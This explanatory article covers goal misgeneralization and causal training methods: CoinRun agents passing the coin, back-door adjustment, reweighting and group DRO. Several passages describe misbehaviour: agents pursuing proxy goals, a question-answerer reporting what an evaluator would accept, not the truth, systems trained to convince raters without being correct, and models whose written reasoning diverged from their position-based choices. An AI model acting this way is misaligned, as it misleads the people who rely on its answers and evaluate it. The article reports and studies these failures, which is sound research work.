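# Causal methods for training AI models to act on the intended reasons

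## What does it mean for a model to do the right thing for the wrong reason?

A machine learning model learns from examples or rewards, and several features of its situation usually accompany the right answer. Its designers want its behavior to depend on one of them, the intended feature. A proxy feature accompanies the intended feature in the training data but should not drive the behavior. The link between a proxy and the right answer is a spurious correlation if it can vanish or reverse outside the training data. While the link holds, a model that relies on the proxy can behave just like one that relies on the intended feature and earn the same training score. The two models behave differently only in a distinguishing situation, which is one where the intended feature and the proxy call for different behavior. Causal inference, the study of how changing one quantity affects another, provides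 a way to describe which features a model's behavior depends on and some methods for changing that dependence during training.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well game-playing agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Touching any of the fixed or moving obstacles in between kills the character. Collecting the coin gives the only reward. A level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

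In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. A program generated the levels, so layouts and hazards varied and no agent could succeed by memorizing a few sequences of moves. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

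Counting these failures takes some care, because an agent that runs to the right will bump into many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the result on 50,000 levels with moved coins. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. For comparison they wrote a crude script that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right, and the script got the coin in 55.50%. They thought it plausible that the gap of 3.63 points came entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level they found the agent jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in plain view behind it. (Their scoring differs from that of Langosco and colleagues, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.)

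The coin may still have had some influence. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy that ignored the coin would miss it, and their agents missed it somewhat less often.

### Failures of capability and failures of goal

Many trained systems fail when conditions change, but most don't fail the way the CoinRun agent did. In slides on the experiment, Langosco and colleagues compare it with a test in which they altered the contrast of the image the agent receives. That test produced a failure of capability, because the agent's skills did not carry over to the altered images. In the levels where the coin was moved, the agent kept its skills but used them to reach the wrong place.

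This second kind of failure is called goal misgeneralization. The agent stays competent in situations unlike those in training, known as out-of-distribution situations, but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. This proxy goal leads to nearly the same behavior as the intended goal in training, but to different behavior elsewhere.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's path through its environment. Either the agent is pursuing some reward, or it is a "device", a fixed rule that maps each observation to an action with no goal behind it. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the first explanation makes the path more probable but the path earns little of the intended reward. They tested this on constructed paths in a small grid. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading reliably to the goal's old location were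 goal-directed, and 0.0674 for paths that mixed random wandering with a memorized route. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition does not fix what counts as low reward. The definition also becomes very hard to compute outside toy worlds. A more practical check is to score an agent on the suspected proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this for simulated mice in mazes, scoring them with a reward for reaching the corner that was not used in training. The scores suggest that mice that failed to go for the cheese were still skilled enough to pursue the corner.

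A model can do the right thing for the wrong reason even when its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a three-dimensional world that had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot often walked the correct route, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too and kept losing reward, although it received its past reward as an input and could in principle have noticed. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent.

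The penalties were accurate throughout, and the agent never earned anything in training for following a bot as such. The distinction matters in practice because the agent did far worse by competently pursuing the wrong goal than it would have by acting at random. Moving at random or doing nothing would usually have earned a score of 0 or 1.

Shah and colleagues therefore distinguish goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, in which the feedback itself is wrong and the model does well according to that feedback. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same distinction. Its example of faulty feedback is an experiment in which ratings of answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, without making the answers more correct. For goal misgeneralization, it uses the coin example.

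An obvious objection to the CoinRun example is that the coin was always at the end of the level in training, so there was no reason to expect the agent to pick the coin as its goal. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) grant this in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, but reply that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard. They expect richer environments to contain proxies that track the reward just as reliably during training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally proves that training can leave the goal ambiguous in this way.

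### Policies, reinforcement learning and reward models

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent chooses its actions. In CoinRun, the policy takes in the pixels on the screen and returns a move. A language model is also a policy. Its input is the text so far, and its action is the next piece of text. No one wrote a goal into such a network. Koch and colleagues say an agent has a goal only in the sense that describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does.

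In reinforcement learning, a policy acts, the environment returns a number as reward, and an algorithm changes the policy's network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The CoinRun agents had an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which estimated future reward to guide the actor's learning. The reward shapes the policy only through the situations that come up in training. CoinRun's reward function would have scored the agents correctly on a level with the coin in the middle, but the original training included no such levels.

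For many tasks, nobody can write the reward as a formula, so developers ask people or another AI system which of two outputs is better and train a reward model to predict these preferences. They then use its scores as the reward when they train the policy with reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding assistant trained this way, using programmers' comparisons of proposed code changes. In their story, whose details they call implausible, the assistant ends up with the proxy goal of getting people to click "merge". A reward model can make the same kind of mistake one step earlier, by giving high scores to something that merely accompanies good work. Both are cases of causal confusion, in which a policy or a reward model treats a correlate of good behavior as its cause.

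Current frontier systems go through several rounds of training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, list pretraining on raw data, fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. To see how one round affects the next, they trained 108 small agents to find an object of a given shape and color in a maze, some with a single target and some with two targets in succession. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. Training had not specified which object to choose in these pairs, but a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing. Agents also kept favoring features of their first target after training on the second.

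Shape mattered more than color in these mazes. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in theirs, where an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line (89% of 102 trials). Which feature an agent follows apparently depends on details of the setup, and all of these experiments used toy environments.

### What counts as a reason

Here, a model's reason for an action is whatever the action depends on under an intervention. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that the variable no longer depends on its usual causes. For example, if an agent takes the same route after someone moves a coin and changes nothing else, the coin was not the reason for the route.

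Interventions can also separate one proxy from another. "Run to the wall" and "keep moving right" fit the CoinRun agent's behavior equally well, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The agent kept going through the wall in all 114 cases in which it reached it, so the actor had learned to move right. The critic, however, gave its highest value estimates near the end wall, just before the agent passed through, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its output across 950 images. Two parts of one system may therefore depend on different proxies, so even the phrase "the agent's reason" can be too coarse.

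A model's reason, in this sense, does not include what the model says about itself. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes language models trained on multiple-choice questions whose factually correct answer was always labeled A. The models learned to choose by position, and their written reasoning diverged from the options they picked. Anyone relying on that reasoning would have misjudged why the models chose as they did.

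### Seeing a proxy and setting a proxy

A causal graph records which variables directly affect which others, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Shah and colleagues mention a program for reading chest X-rays that was more likely to predict pneumonia for images from hospitals whose patients were in worse health. A simplified version of that case needs four variables:

**label ← lung signs ← hospital → scanner mark**

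The lung signs are the intended feature, and a mark that some scanners leave on the image is the proxy. The hospital is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even though neither causes the other. Some hospitals treat sicker patients, which affects the lung signs, and hospitals own different scanners, which affects the mark.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that half the images come from hospital A, where 80% of patients have pneumonia, and half from hospital B, where 20% do. The mark appears on 90% of A's images and 10% of B's. Of all marked images, then, 90% come from A, and

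P(pneumonia | mark) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

For unmarked images the same sum gives 0.26. The mark looks like a strong sign of disease.

Now suppose that a technician stamps the mark on every image, whichever hospital it came from. The standard notation for this intervention is do(mark). Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, describe its effect on the graph: the arrow into the variable that someone has set disappears, and every other arrow stays. Without the arrow from hospital to mark, a marked image carries no information about where it came from, and each hospital counts with its ordinary share:

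P(pneumonia | do(mark)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50.

That is the overall rate of pneumonia, and do(no mark) gives the same figure. The two calculations differ only in how much weight each hospital gets. Kaddour and colleagues give a more everyday example, an espresso machine. Its gauge is a good guide to the boiler pressure, but forcing the needle to zero does not change the pressure.

So far the graph describes the world, where no arrow runs from the mark to the label. A trained model adds another variable, its prediction, and there may well be an arrow from the mark to that prediction. The mark improves the guess when the lung signs are faint, and Kaddour and colleagues remark that it would be wasteful for a model to ignore such information unless forced to. We can test for the arrow by adding or erasing marks and checking whether the predictions change.

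A counterfactual describes what would have happened in an individual case if something had been different, whereas an intervention describes what happens across a population. For example, given this patient, image and label, we can ask what the label would have been without the mark. Kaddour and colleagues describe the calculation in three steps: infer from the observations whatever was particular to the case (here, the patient's lungs and hospital), change the one variable, and work out the consequences with everything else as it was. The patient's label stays the same without the mark, so a prediction that changes with the mark depends on the wrong thing.

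Ordinary training data alone cannot settle questions about interventions. Kaddour and colleagues show that causal graphs with arrows in opposite directions can imply the same statistical pattern, so answering these questions requires some knowledge beyond the correlations. Causal training methods bring in that knowledge in different ways. Causal adjustment reweights, stratifies or conditions on variables so that the remaining association reflects a causal effect. Invariance methods favor features that predict the right answer in the same way in every environment, meaning each source or condition of data collection. Counterfactual training uses pairs of examples that differ only in a chosen feature and its consequences.

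## Why does ordinary training leave the model's reason undetermined?

If a model that relies on a proxy gets the same training score as one that relies on the intended feature, the score gives no basis for choosing between them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* formalizes this as a lemma about goals.

### Two goals with the same best policies

The lemma uses a causal influence diagram, a causal graph that also includes the agent's decisions and a utility, which is a number measuring how well the agent achieved some goal. A change of circumstances is an intervention on this graph. For instance, moving the coin in CoinRun replaces the rule that places the coin and leaves the rest of the game unchanged. Each set of circumstances is called a distribution, and developers can train on only some of them. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy achieves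 the highest possible expected utility on each one.

Let U be the utility function used in training and U′ another utility function. The training environment is ambiguous between them if U and U′ have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. U′ diverges substantially from U if, on some distribution, every optimal policy for U′ scores very poorly under U. In CoinRun, for example, U could reward collecting the coin while U′ rewards reaching the right-hand end. The two agree as long as the coin is at that end, but diverge when it is placed elsewhere.

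Goal misgeneralization then has a formal definition. The agent is robustly capable by U on the training distributions. On the new distributions it is robustly capable by U′ but does very badly by U. (The definition puts no number on "very badly", so it shares that gap with the definition of Langosco and colleagues.)

Now suppose that the environment is ambiguous between U and U′, that U′ diverges substantially from U, and that the training strategy may output any agent that is robustly capable by U on the training distributions. A training strategy here means the whole package of objective, data and algorithm. By the lemma, such a strategy may output an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof constructs one:

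1. Take an agent that is optimal for U′ on every possible distribution, and whose model of the world is correct.
2. Because of the ambiguity, any policy that is optimal for U′ on a training distribution is also optimal for U there. So this agent is robustly capable by U throughout training.
3. The strategy may output any such agent, so it may output this one.
4. Because U′ diverges substantially from U, there is a distribution outside training on which the agent does very badly by U. It is still optimal for U′ there, so it misgeneralizes.

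The logic is hard to dispute, but it depends mostly on the third step, which assumes that the strategy is indifferent between capable agents. Part of the paper's definition of indifference is that, for all the developers know, the algorithm may output either agent. The lemma therefore shows that training may produce an unintended goal, but not how likely this is. It is compatible with a training method that produces the intended goal 999 times in 1,000, and also with one that never does.

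The lemma also doesn't apply to strategies that favor one capable agent over another, but such a strategy helps only if it favors the intended goal over the proxy goal. The paper's example of a strategy that isn't indifferent keeps training until the agent passes a threshold of capability. That rules out incompetent agents, but an agent with the proxy goal passes the threshold as easily as an agent with the intended one. Developers can avoid the lemma's conclusion by adding distinguishing situations to the training data, which removes the ambiguity, or by giving the training process some other basis for choosing between agents with equal scores. If the distinguishing situations are rare, however, training for the highest average reward can leave the proxy goal in place.

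### The same gap for honest answers

The paper focuses on a special case, an AI system that answers questions about things its developers cannot observe. It defines an honest answer as the most probable one according to the system's own model of the world. Developers cannot see that model, so they cannot reward honesty directly, but they can reward answers that an evaluator judges to be true. If the system is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are the true ones, so accurate feedback rewards honesty during training.

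Suppose a system is trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. Reporting whether the code is correct and reporting what the engineer would say earn the same reward on every training example, but they give different answers when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to find. The paper calls a system that reports what the engineer would say an evaluation simulator. The paper's impossibility theorem follows from applying the lemma to two goals, giving true answers and giving the evaluator's answers. If the evaluator is perfect in training but errs on some distribution outside it, an indifferent strategy may produce the evaluation simulator.

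If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system gives the evaluator's answer where it differs from the honest one, because the evaluator's answer earns the reward. This is a fault in the feedback, so it is closer to what Shah and colleagues call specification gaming than to goal misgeneralization. Random mistakes do less harm, since a system that cannot predict them may still do best by answering honestly.

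According to the abstract of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, no strategy based only on feedback about behavior is guaranteed to produce an honest agent. This claim is broader than the paper's theorem, which covers only strategies that are indifferent between capable agents. Real training algorithms may well not be indifferent.

### What tips the balance

Real training algorithms have biases, and Brown and Young measured some of them in maze experiments. They trained 108 agents, 12 on a single target and 96 on two targets in succession. Agents gained 1 point for reaching the target and lost 0.1 for every other step. Some test pairs included a color or shape that had not appeared in any agent's training.

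The agents generally preferred shape to color, but this depended on the shape. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses of any color to red objects of any shape. The agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black, which was also the color of the maze walls, had the least influence of any feature. Brown and Young attribute the general preference for shape to the kind of network they used, an image-processing design known to favor shape.

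An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second round. When the two targets shared a feature, the old preference also limited how strongly the agent came to prefer the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone did.

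Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model of how values form. It gives each object a value v, which is the sum of the values of its color and its shape. The higher v is, the more likely the agent is to go for the object. Training on a target changes the feature values by an amount proportional to

(1 − τv) × p × (1 − p),

where p is the probability that the agent goes for the target and τ is a fitted constant. A table of fitted numbers distributes this change over the features, so that a cross gains value faster than a diamond does. The change shrinks to nothing as v approaches 1/τ. At that point the agent pursues the target reliably enough, and training stops pushing, whichever feature supplied the value.

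Suppose an agent starts with no preferences and trains on a red cross until v reaches 1/τ. With the fitted numbers, the model's formula then makes a blue cross worth about 63% as much to the agent as the red cross, and a red diamond about 29%. If the agent had trained on a red diamond instead, a red cross would already be worth 42% of the final value before it earned any reward. A second round of training, on the red cross, would have to supply only the remaining 58%, and part of that would go to red. An early proxy that still earns reward can therefore reduce the pressure to learn anything else.

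Predicting an agent's choices from its training history alone is harder than predicting them from its other choices. To attempt it, Brown and Young added 190 agents, most of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, and fitted a model with 57 parameters to all 298 agents together. The model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of the pairs with a clear preference, or 79.03% when they left out the runs in which the agent reached neither object. On the first measure, a version given only the last target scored 77.28%, and a version given all the targets but not their order scored 87.10%. The order of training therefore mattered less overall than the case of the red diamond and red cross might suggest. The model's error was hardly larger on training histories that Brown and Young had held back from the fitting.

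These results partly answer the question the lemma leaves open. The reward did not determine the goal, but the outcome was far from random, and someone who knew the network's biases could have predicted much of it. But those biases were unrelated to what a designer might have intended. The predictions also required first training a few hundred agents in the same mazes, all with the same kind of network and algorithm, and each from a single random starting point. No one can do that for a frontier model, whose features nobody has listed.

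### Does understanding the world settle the goal?

One might hope that the problem fades as agents become more capable, because an agent that knows what causes what should be harder to fool with a coincidence. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives the best formal support for this hope. It proves that any agent able to adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

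The proof shows how to recover the causal model from the agent's decisions. In a simplified version with invented numbers, an agent scores a point for correctly guessing whether a patient has a disease. The disease rate is 20%, so the agent guesses "no". Someone then tells the agent that an outside process will give each patient the disease with probability q and otherwise leave the patient alone. The rate becomes q + (1 − q) × 0.2, and the best guess changes to "yes" when this passes one half, at q = 0.375. An observer who sees only the value of q at which the agent switches can calculate the original 20%. Repeating this with another variable held fixed, such as whether the patient was vaccinated, gives the disease rate under that intervention. If the rate differs between vaccinated and unvaccinated patients, there is a causal path from vaccination to the disease.

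Richens and Everitt show that, for almost all environments that meet their conditions, this kind of questioning recovers the whole causal graph of the variables that affect utility, including those the agent never observes. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible utility, the questioning still recovers an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, an agent with the causal model can work out good policies for all these changes.

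But working backward requires knowing the agent's utility function. Suppose it penalizes a missed case of the disease three times as heavily as a false alarm. With the same 20% belief, the agent now switches when the rate passes one quarter, at q = 0.0625. An observer who assumed equal penalties would conclude that the agent believed the disease rate was about 47%. Richens and Everitt therefore take the utility function as known and exclude changes to it from those the agent must handle.

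This limits what the theorem can do for alignment. They point out that an agent can use a causal model to pursue any objective defined over the same variables. In their example, a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received an unfamiliar treatment needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. A doctor who wanted to discharge patients as fast as possible, healthy or not, would need much the same knowledge. The misgeneralizing agent in the lemma's proof also has a correct model of the world, which includes the fact that moving the coin separates it from the end of the level, but the agent still goes to the end of the level.

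Another limitation in applying the theorem to a trained agent is that it assumes the agent does well by the given utility function under a very wide range of changes. An agent that did well by the intended utility under all of them would not be misgeneralizing. The theorem does not show that training produces such an agent, and Richens and Everitt note that training cannot produce one if the training data do not contain enough information to identify the causal model. Their proof also covers only tasks in which the decision does not affect the environment, such as classification. This excludes games like CoinRun, though they expect the result to extend to them.

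*General agents contain world models* (2025) is about agents that can pursue many different goals, rather than one goal in many environments. These agents must also have learned how their actions change the world, unless they care only about immediate results, in which case they can act optimally without that knowledge. The goal is given to the agent as an input, so the result again concerns what the agent knows and leaves open which goal it would pursue if its training had been ambiguous.

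### Scale and causal confusion

Researchers disagree about whether current training methods produce good causal models at all. In 2022 some alignment researchers argued that causal confusion could be a lasting limit on training ever larger networks on ever larger fixed datasets. Such training minimizes the average error on the data, so it favors learning spurious correlations that reduce that error. More varied data may not help if the confounder is missing from the data.

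The chest X-rays from hospitals A and B can illustrate this. Among marked images there, 74% showed pneumonia. Suppose that the developers add an equal number of images from hospital C, where 20% of patients have pneumonia and the mark appears on 90% of images. The figure for marked images becomes

P(pneumonia | mark) = (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.48.

Among marked patients, the true rate of disease is 80% at A and 20% at B and C. When the lung signs are too faint to help, a model that cannot tell the hospitals apart will predict 48% for all marked patients, which is too low at A and too high at B and C. More images from the same hospitals would make the 48% estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong at every hospital. The problem arises only when the intended feature leaves some uncertainty, because the mark would add nothing if the lung signs always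 settled the diagnosis.

When people use a predictive model to act, the actions are interventions, which can break the correlations the model learned from observation. A model deployed as an agent may therefore create unfamiliar situations for itself faster than further training can correct it.

Some defenders of scaling replied that a large network could infer the missing confounder, for example by recognizing each hospital's style of image. That would help in the X-ray case, but without hospital labels or experiments there would be no way to confirm that the network had inferred the right variable. Others argued that a causal explanation accounts for many correlations at once, whereas each spurious correlation has to be stored separately, so a network under pressure to compress its data should come to favor the causal explanation. This is plausible for the broad structure of the world,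 but less convincing for a proxy that lowers the error on the training data, because a network can learn the causal explanation and keep the proxy as well.

The reply that has held up best is that a language model could learn a good deal about causes from text, without intervening on anything. Books and papers are full of causal explanations and reports of other people's experiments, and people also learn most of their science by reading. A modest amount of reinforcement learning could then teach the model to apply this knowledge when it acts. The skeptics answered that talking correctly about causes is different from relying on them, and they thought the most important open question was how well later training can correct a confused model. If later training has the same kind of objective as before, it may just replace old spurious correlations with new ones.

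Later evidence gives the defenders some support. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, trained models to play video games by copying more than 8,300 hours of human play. This is a hard case for the defenders because the models only watched recorded play, yet their causal reasoning improved with model size and the amount of data. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) describes language models trained on questions about interventions and counterfactuals in simulated systems. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of questions, and starting with small systems before moving to larger ones helped. This is weaker evidence about ordinary scaling, since the training data were causal by design.

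*CausalGame* (2026) tests language-model agents in games whose outcomes depend on a hidden causal mechanism. The agents mostly failed to identify the mechanism, and the rare runs with the best possible outcome still scored zero for causal reasoning because the agents had found what worked by trial and error. Spending more computation on reasoning made no reliable difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its standard setting, 67.8% at a higher one and 65.4% at the highest, and these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. This comparison varied how long the model reasoned, not its size or the amount of training data, so it does not contradict Yue and colleagues. It does show that success at a task can be a poor guide to whether an agent has understood it. Tool-using agents have likewise picked up shortcuts while becoming more competent.

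## How does causal adjustment remove the influence of a known proxy?

If developers suspect a particular proxy and have recorded it for every training example, they can correct for it directly. The X-ray calculation that gave each hospital its ordinary share made this kind of correction using the back-door formula.

### The back-door formula

Let X be the variable that someone sets, Y the outcome, and Z a third variable that may confound them. Then

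P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z),

where the sum runs over all values z. The formula compares cases that share the same value of Z, then averages the results according to how common each value is in the whole population. Ordinary conditioning uses P(z | x) for the averaging instead, which is how hospital A came to dominate the figure for marked images.

The formula is correct only if Z meets the back-door criterion. Z must not include any effect of X, and it must block every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. In the X-ray graph, the only such path runs from the mark back to the hospital and then through the lung signs to the label. Comparing images from the same hospital blocks that path.

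Weighting the images has the same effect. Kaddour and colleagues explain that intervening on a variable deletes one factor from the joint probability of all the variables, the probability of that variable given its causes. Here that factor is P(mark | hospital), so each marked image gets the weight P(mark) / P(mark | hospital). Half of all images have the mark, so a marked image from hospital A gets 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56, and one from hospital B gets 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Of every 100 marked images, the 90 from A and the 10 from B now count for 50 each, which lowers the pneumonia rate among marked images from 74% to 50%.

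### Weights for a training set

Often nobody has recorded the confounder, but the data do include the label y and the proxy a. For this situation Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, use the weight

w(y, a) = P(y) × P(a) / P(y, a).

Each training example is weighted by how often its combination of label and proxy would occur if the two were independent, divided by how often it actually occurs. Training then minimizes the weighted loss.

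In a dataset of 1,000 cases with two equally common labels, a proxy might agree with the label 90% of the time. If the proxy and the label were independent, each of the four combinations of their values, or cells, would hold a quarter of the cases.

| Cell | Cases | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1, proxy present | 450 | 0.25 / 0.45 ≈ 0.56 | 250 |
| Label 1, proxy absent | 50 | 0.25 / 0.05 = 5 | 250 |
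| Label 0, proxy present | 50 | 0.25 / 0.05 = 5 | 250 |
| Label 0, proxy absent | 450 | 0.25 / 0.45 ≈ 0.56 | 250 |

A model that followed only the proxy would be right on 90% of the raw data but 50% of the weighted data, so the weights remove the advantage of following the proxy.

Reweighting makes the average less precise, because 100 cases now have half the total weight. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise average. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 1,000² / 2,778 = 360. If the proxy agrees with the label 99% of the time, the two small cells hold 5 cases each, each of these ten cases gets a weight of 50, and the effective sample size is about 40. A few mislabeled images among the ten could then seriously distort the result.

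At 100% agreement, two cells are empty, and computing their weights would require dividing by zero. Adjustment therefore requires overlap, meaning that every combination of intended and proxy feature occurs in the data. When the label follows the intended feature closely, developers can check for overlap using the combinations of label and proxy. The original CoinRun levels had no overlap because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Reweighting those levels, or adding more like them, could not have separated the influence of the coin from that of the wall.

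Makar and colleagues prove that the best predictor on the weighted data uses only the intended feature. Its expected loss also stays the same however the link between proxy and label changes. Besides overlap, they assume that the label and the proxy do not cause each other, that the label affects the input only through the intended feature, and that the input contains enough information to recover that feature exactly.

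Weighting makes the results highly variable, so the method adds a penalty that pushes the network's internal representation to have the same distribution with and without the proxy. This penalty must also be weighted. In the raw data, images with the proxy also differ in the intended feature, so an unweighted penalty would discourage the network from representing that feature.

### Adjusting for the wrong variable

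The proof assumes that the label produces the intended feature, as a bird's species produces its shape in a photograph. In the X-ray graph, the arrow runs from the lung signs to the label instead, and the same weights can make predictions worse. Suppose that 90% of patients with clear lung signs have pneumonia and 10% of the others do, at either hospital. A model that can detect the signs should predict 90% for a patient who has them, with or without a mark. But after weighting by label and mark, the best prediction for such a patient is 76% with the mark and 96% without it.

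This happens because marked images do come from sicker patients. The weights force marked and unmarked images to show the same rate of pneumonia, which makes a marked patient look healthier than the lungs suggest. Weighting by both hospital and mark avoids this and gives 90% in both cases. The right weights therefore depend on the causal graph. *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps* (2021) describes a procedure that first checks whether the observed variables determine the interventional distribution, then derives resampling weights from the graph. If the variables don't determine it, no technique can fully remove the bias.

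Another mistake is to adjust for a mediator, a variable that lies on the path from the intended feature to the outcome. Suppose a model predicts which patients will need intensive care. Lung signs raise the chance of low blood oxygen from 10% to 70%. Low oxygen adds 50 percentage points to the chance of needing intensive care, and the signs add another 10 directly. The total effect of the signs is 0.6 × 50 + 10 = 40 points. If developers mistake low oxygen for a proxy and hold it fixed, only the 10 points remain, and the model learns to underweight lung signs. Developers who adjust a reward model for response length run the same risk, because a thorough answer may have to be longer.

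A collider is a common effect of two variables, and adjusting for it creates a link between them that did not exist before. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the classic example of two unrelated diseases, either of which is enough to put someone in the hospital. Among hospital patients, those with one disease are less likely to have the other. In a regression example from *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), controlling for a collider changes the coefficient from the correct value of 0.20 to −0.19.

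Developers can make this mistake without using any formula. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) notes that selecting a subset of the data can have the same effect. Suppose pneumonia and the scanner mark each occur in half of 1,000 images, independently of each other, and an archive keeps only images with at least one of the two. Of the 750 images left, all the unmarked ones show pneumonia, but only half the marked ones do. A model trained on this archive could learn that a missing mark indicates pneumonia.

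*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns against adjusting for every recorded variable as a precaution, because adjusting for a variable can introduce bias even if its value was fixed before the treatment.

### Why a large network can ignore the weights

Even correct weights matter only when a model is too simple to fit every example. Such a model must make some errors, and the weights influence where it makes them. A large network can fit all 1,000 cases in the worked example by following the proxy on 900 of them and memorizing the other 100. Its loss is then close to zero in every cell, so it is close to zero under any weights, and the network still relies on the proxy.

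Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, showed that the effect of weights can fade during training. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favored one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights strongly affected the predictions at first, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated these experiments and reached the same conclusion.

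The loss function helps to explain this. Let m be the margin by which a network's score favors the correct answer. When m is large, the standard loss is about e^(−m). Giving the example a weight of 5 changes this to

5 × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 1.6)),

because the natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6. The weight therefore acts like a handicap of 1.6 on the margin. Once a network classifies every example correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores. The margins keep growing, and a fixed handicap matters less and less.

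An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, limits this growth and so preserves some of the handicap. Early stopping ends training before the network has memorized the exceptions. Byrd and Lipton confirmed that an L2 penalty restores part of the effect of weighting, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not. They were uneasy about the remedy because the strength of the causal correction then depends on a setting unrelated to causes, and nobody knows how to choose that setting for this purpose.

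Discarding data from the majority groups can work better than weighting. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that in very large networks, this reduced errors on the minority where weighting failed. In the worked example, it means keeping 50 cases from each cell. The shortcut then fails on 100 of the 200 remaining cases, so it is no better than guessing, and a network that uses it has to memorize those 100 cases. The drawback is the loss of 800 cases.

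Balancing the wrong variable can also reduce a model's accuracy on some groups. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced only the labels of the Waterbirds image set, by discarding images of landbirds. This shrank the already small group of landbirds photographed over water, and accuracy on the worst group fell.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, replaces fixed weights with weights that respond to the model's errors. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into one group for each combination of label and proxy. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, while group DRO minimizes the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

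minimize over θ: max over g of L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the network's parameters and L_g for the average loss in group g. The algorithm keeps a weight for every group. At each step it draws an example, raises the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and updates the network in proportion to the group's weight.

The Waterbirds dataset was built to test this. It consists of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. The background usually matches the bird in the training images, and only 56 of the 4,795 show a waterbird on land. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

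| Training setup | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, trained to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

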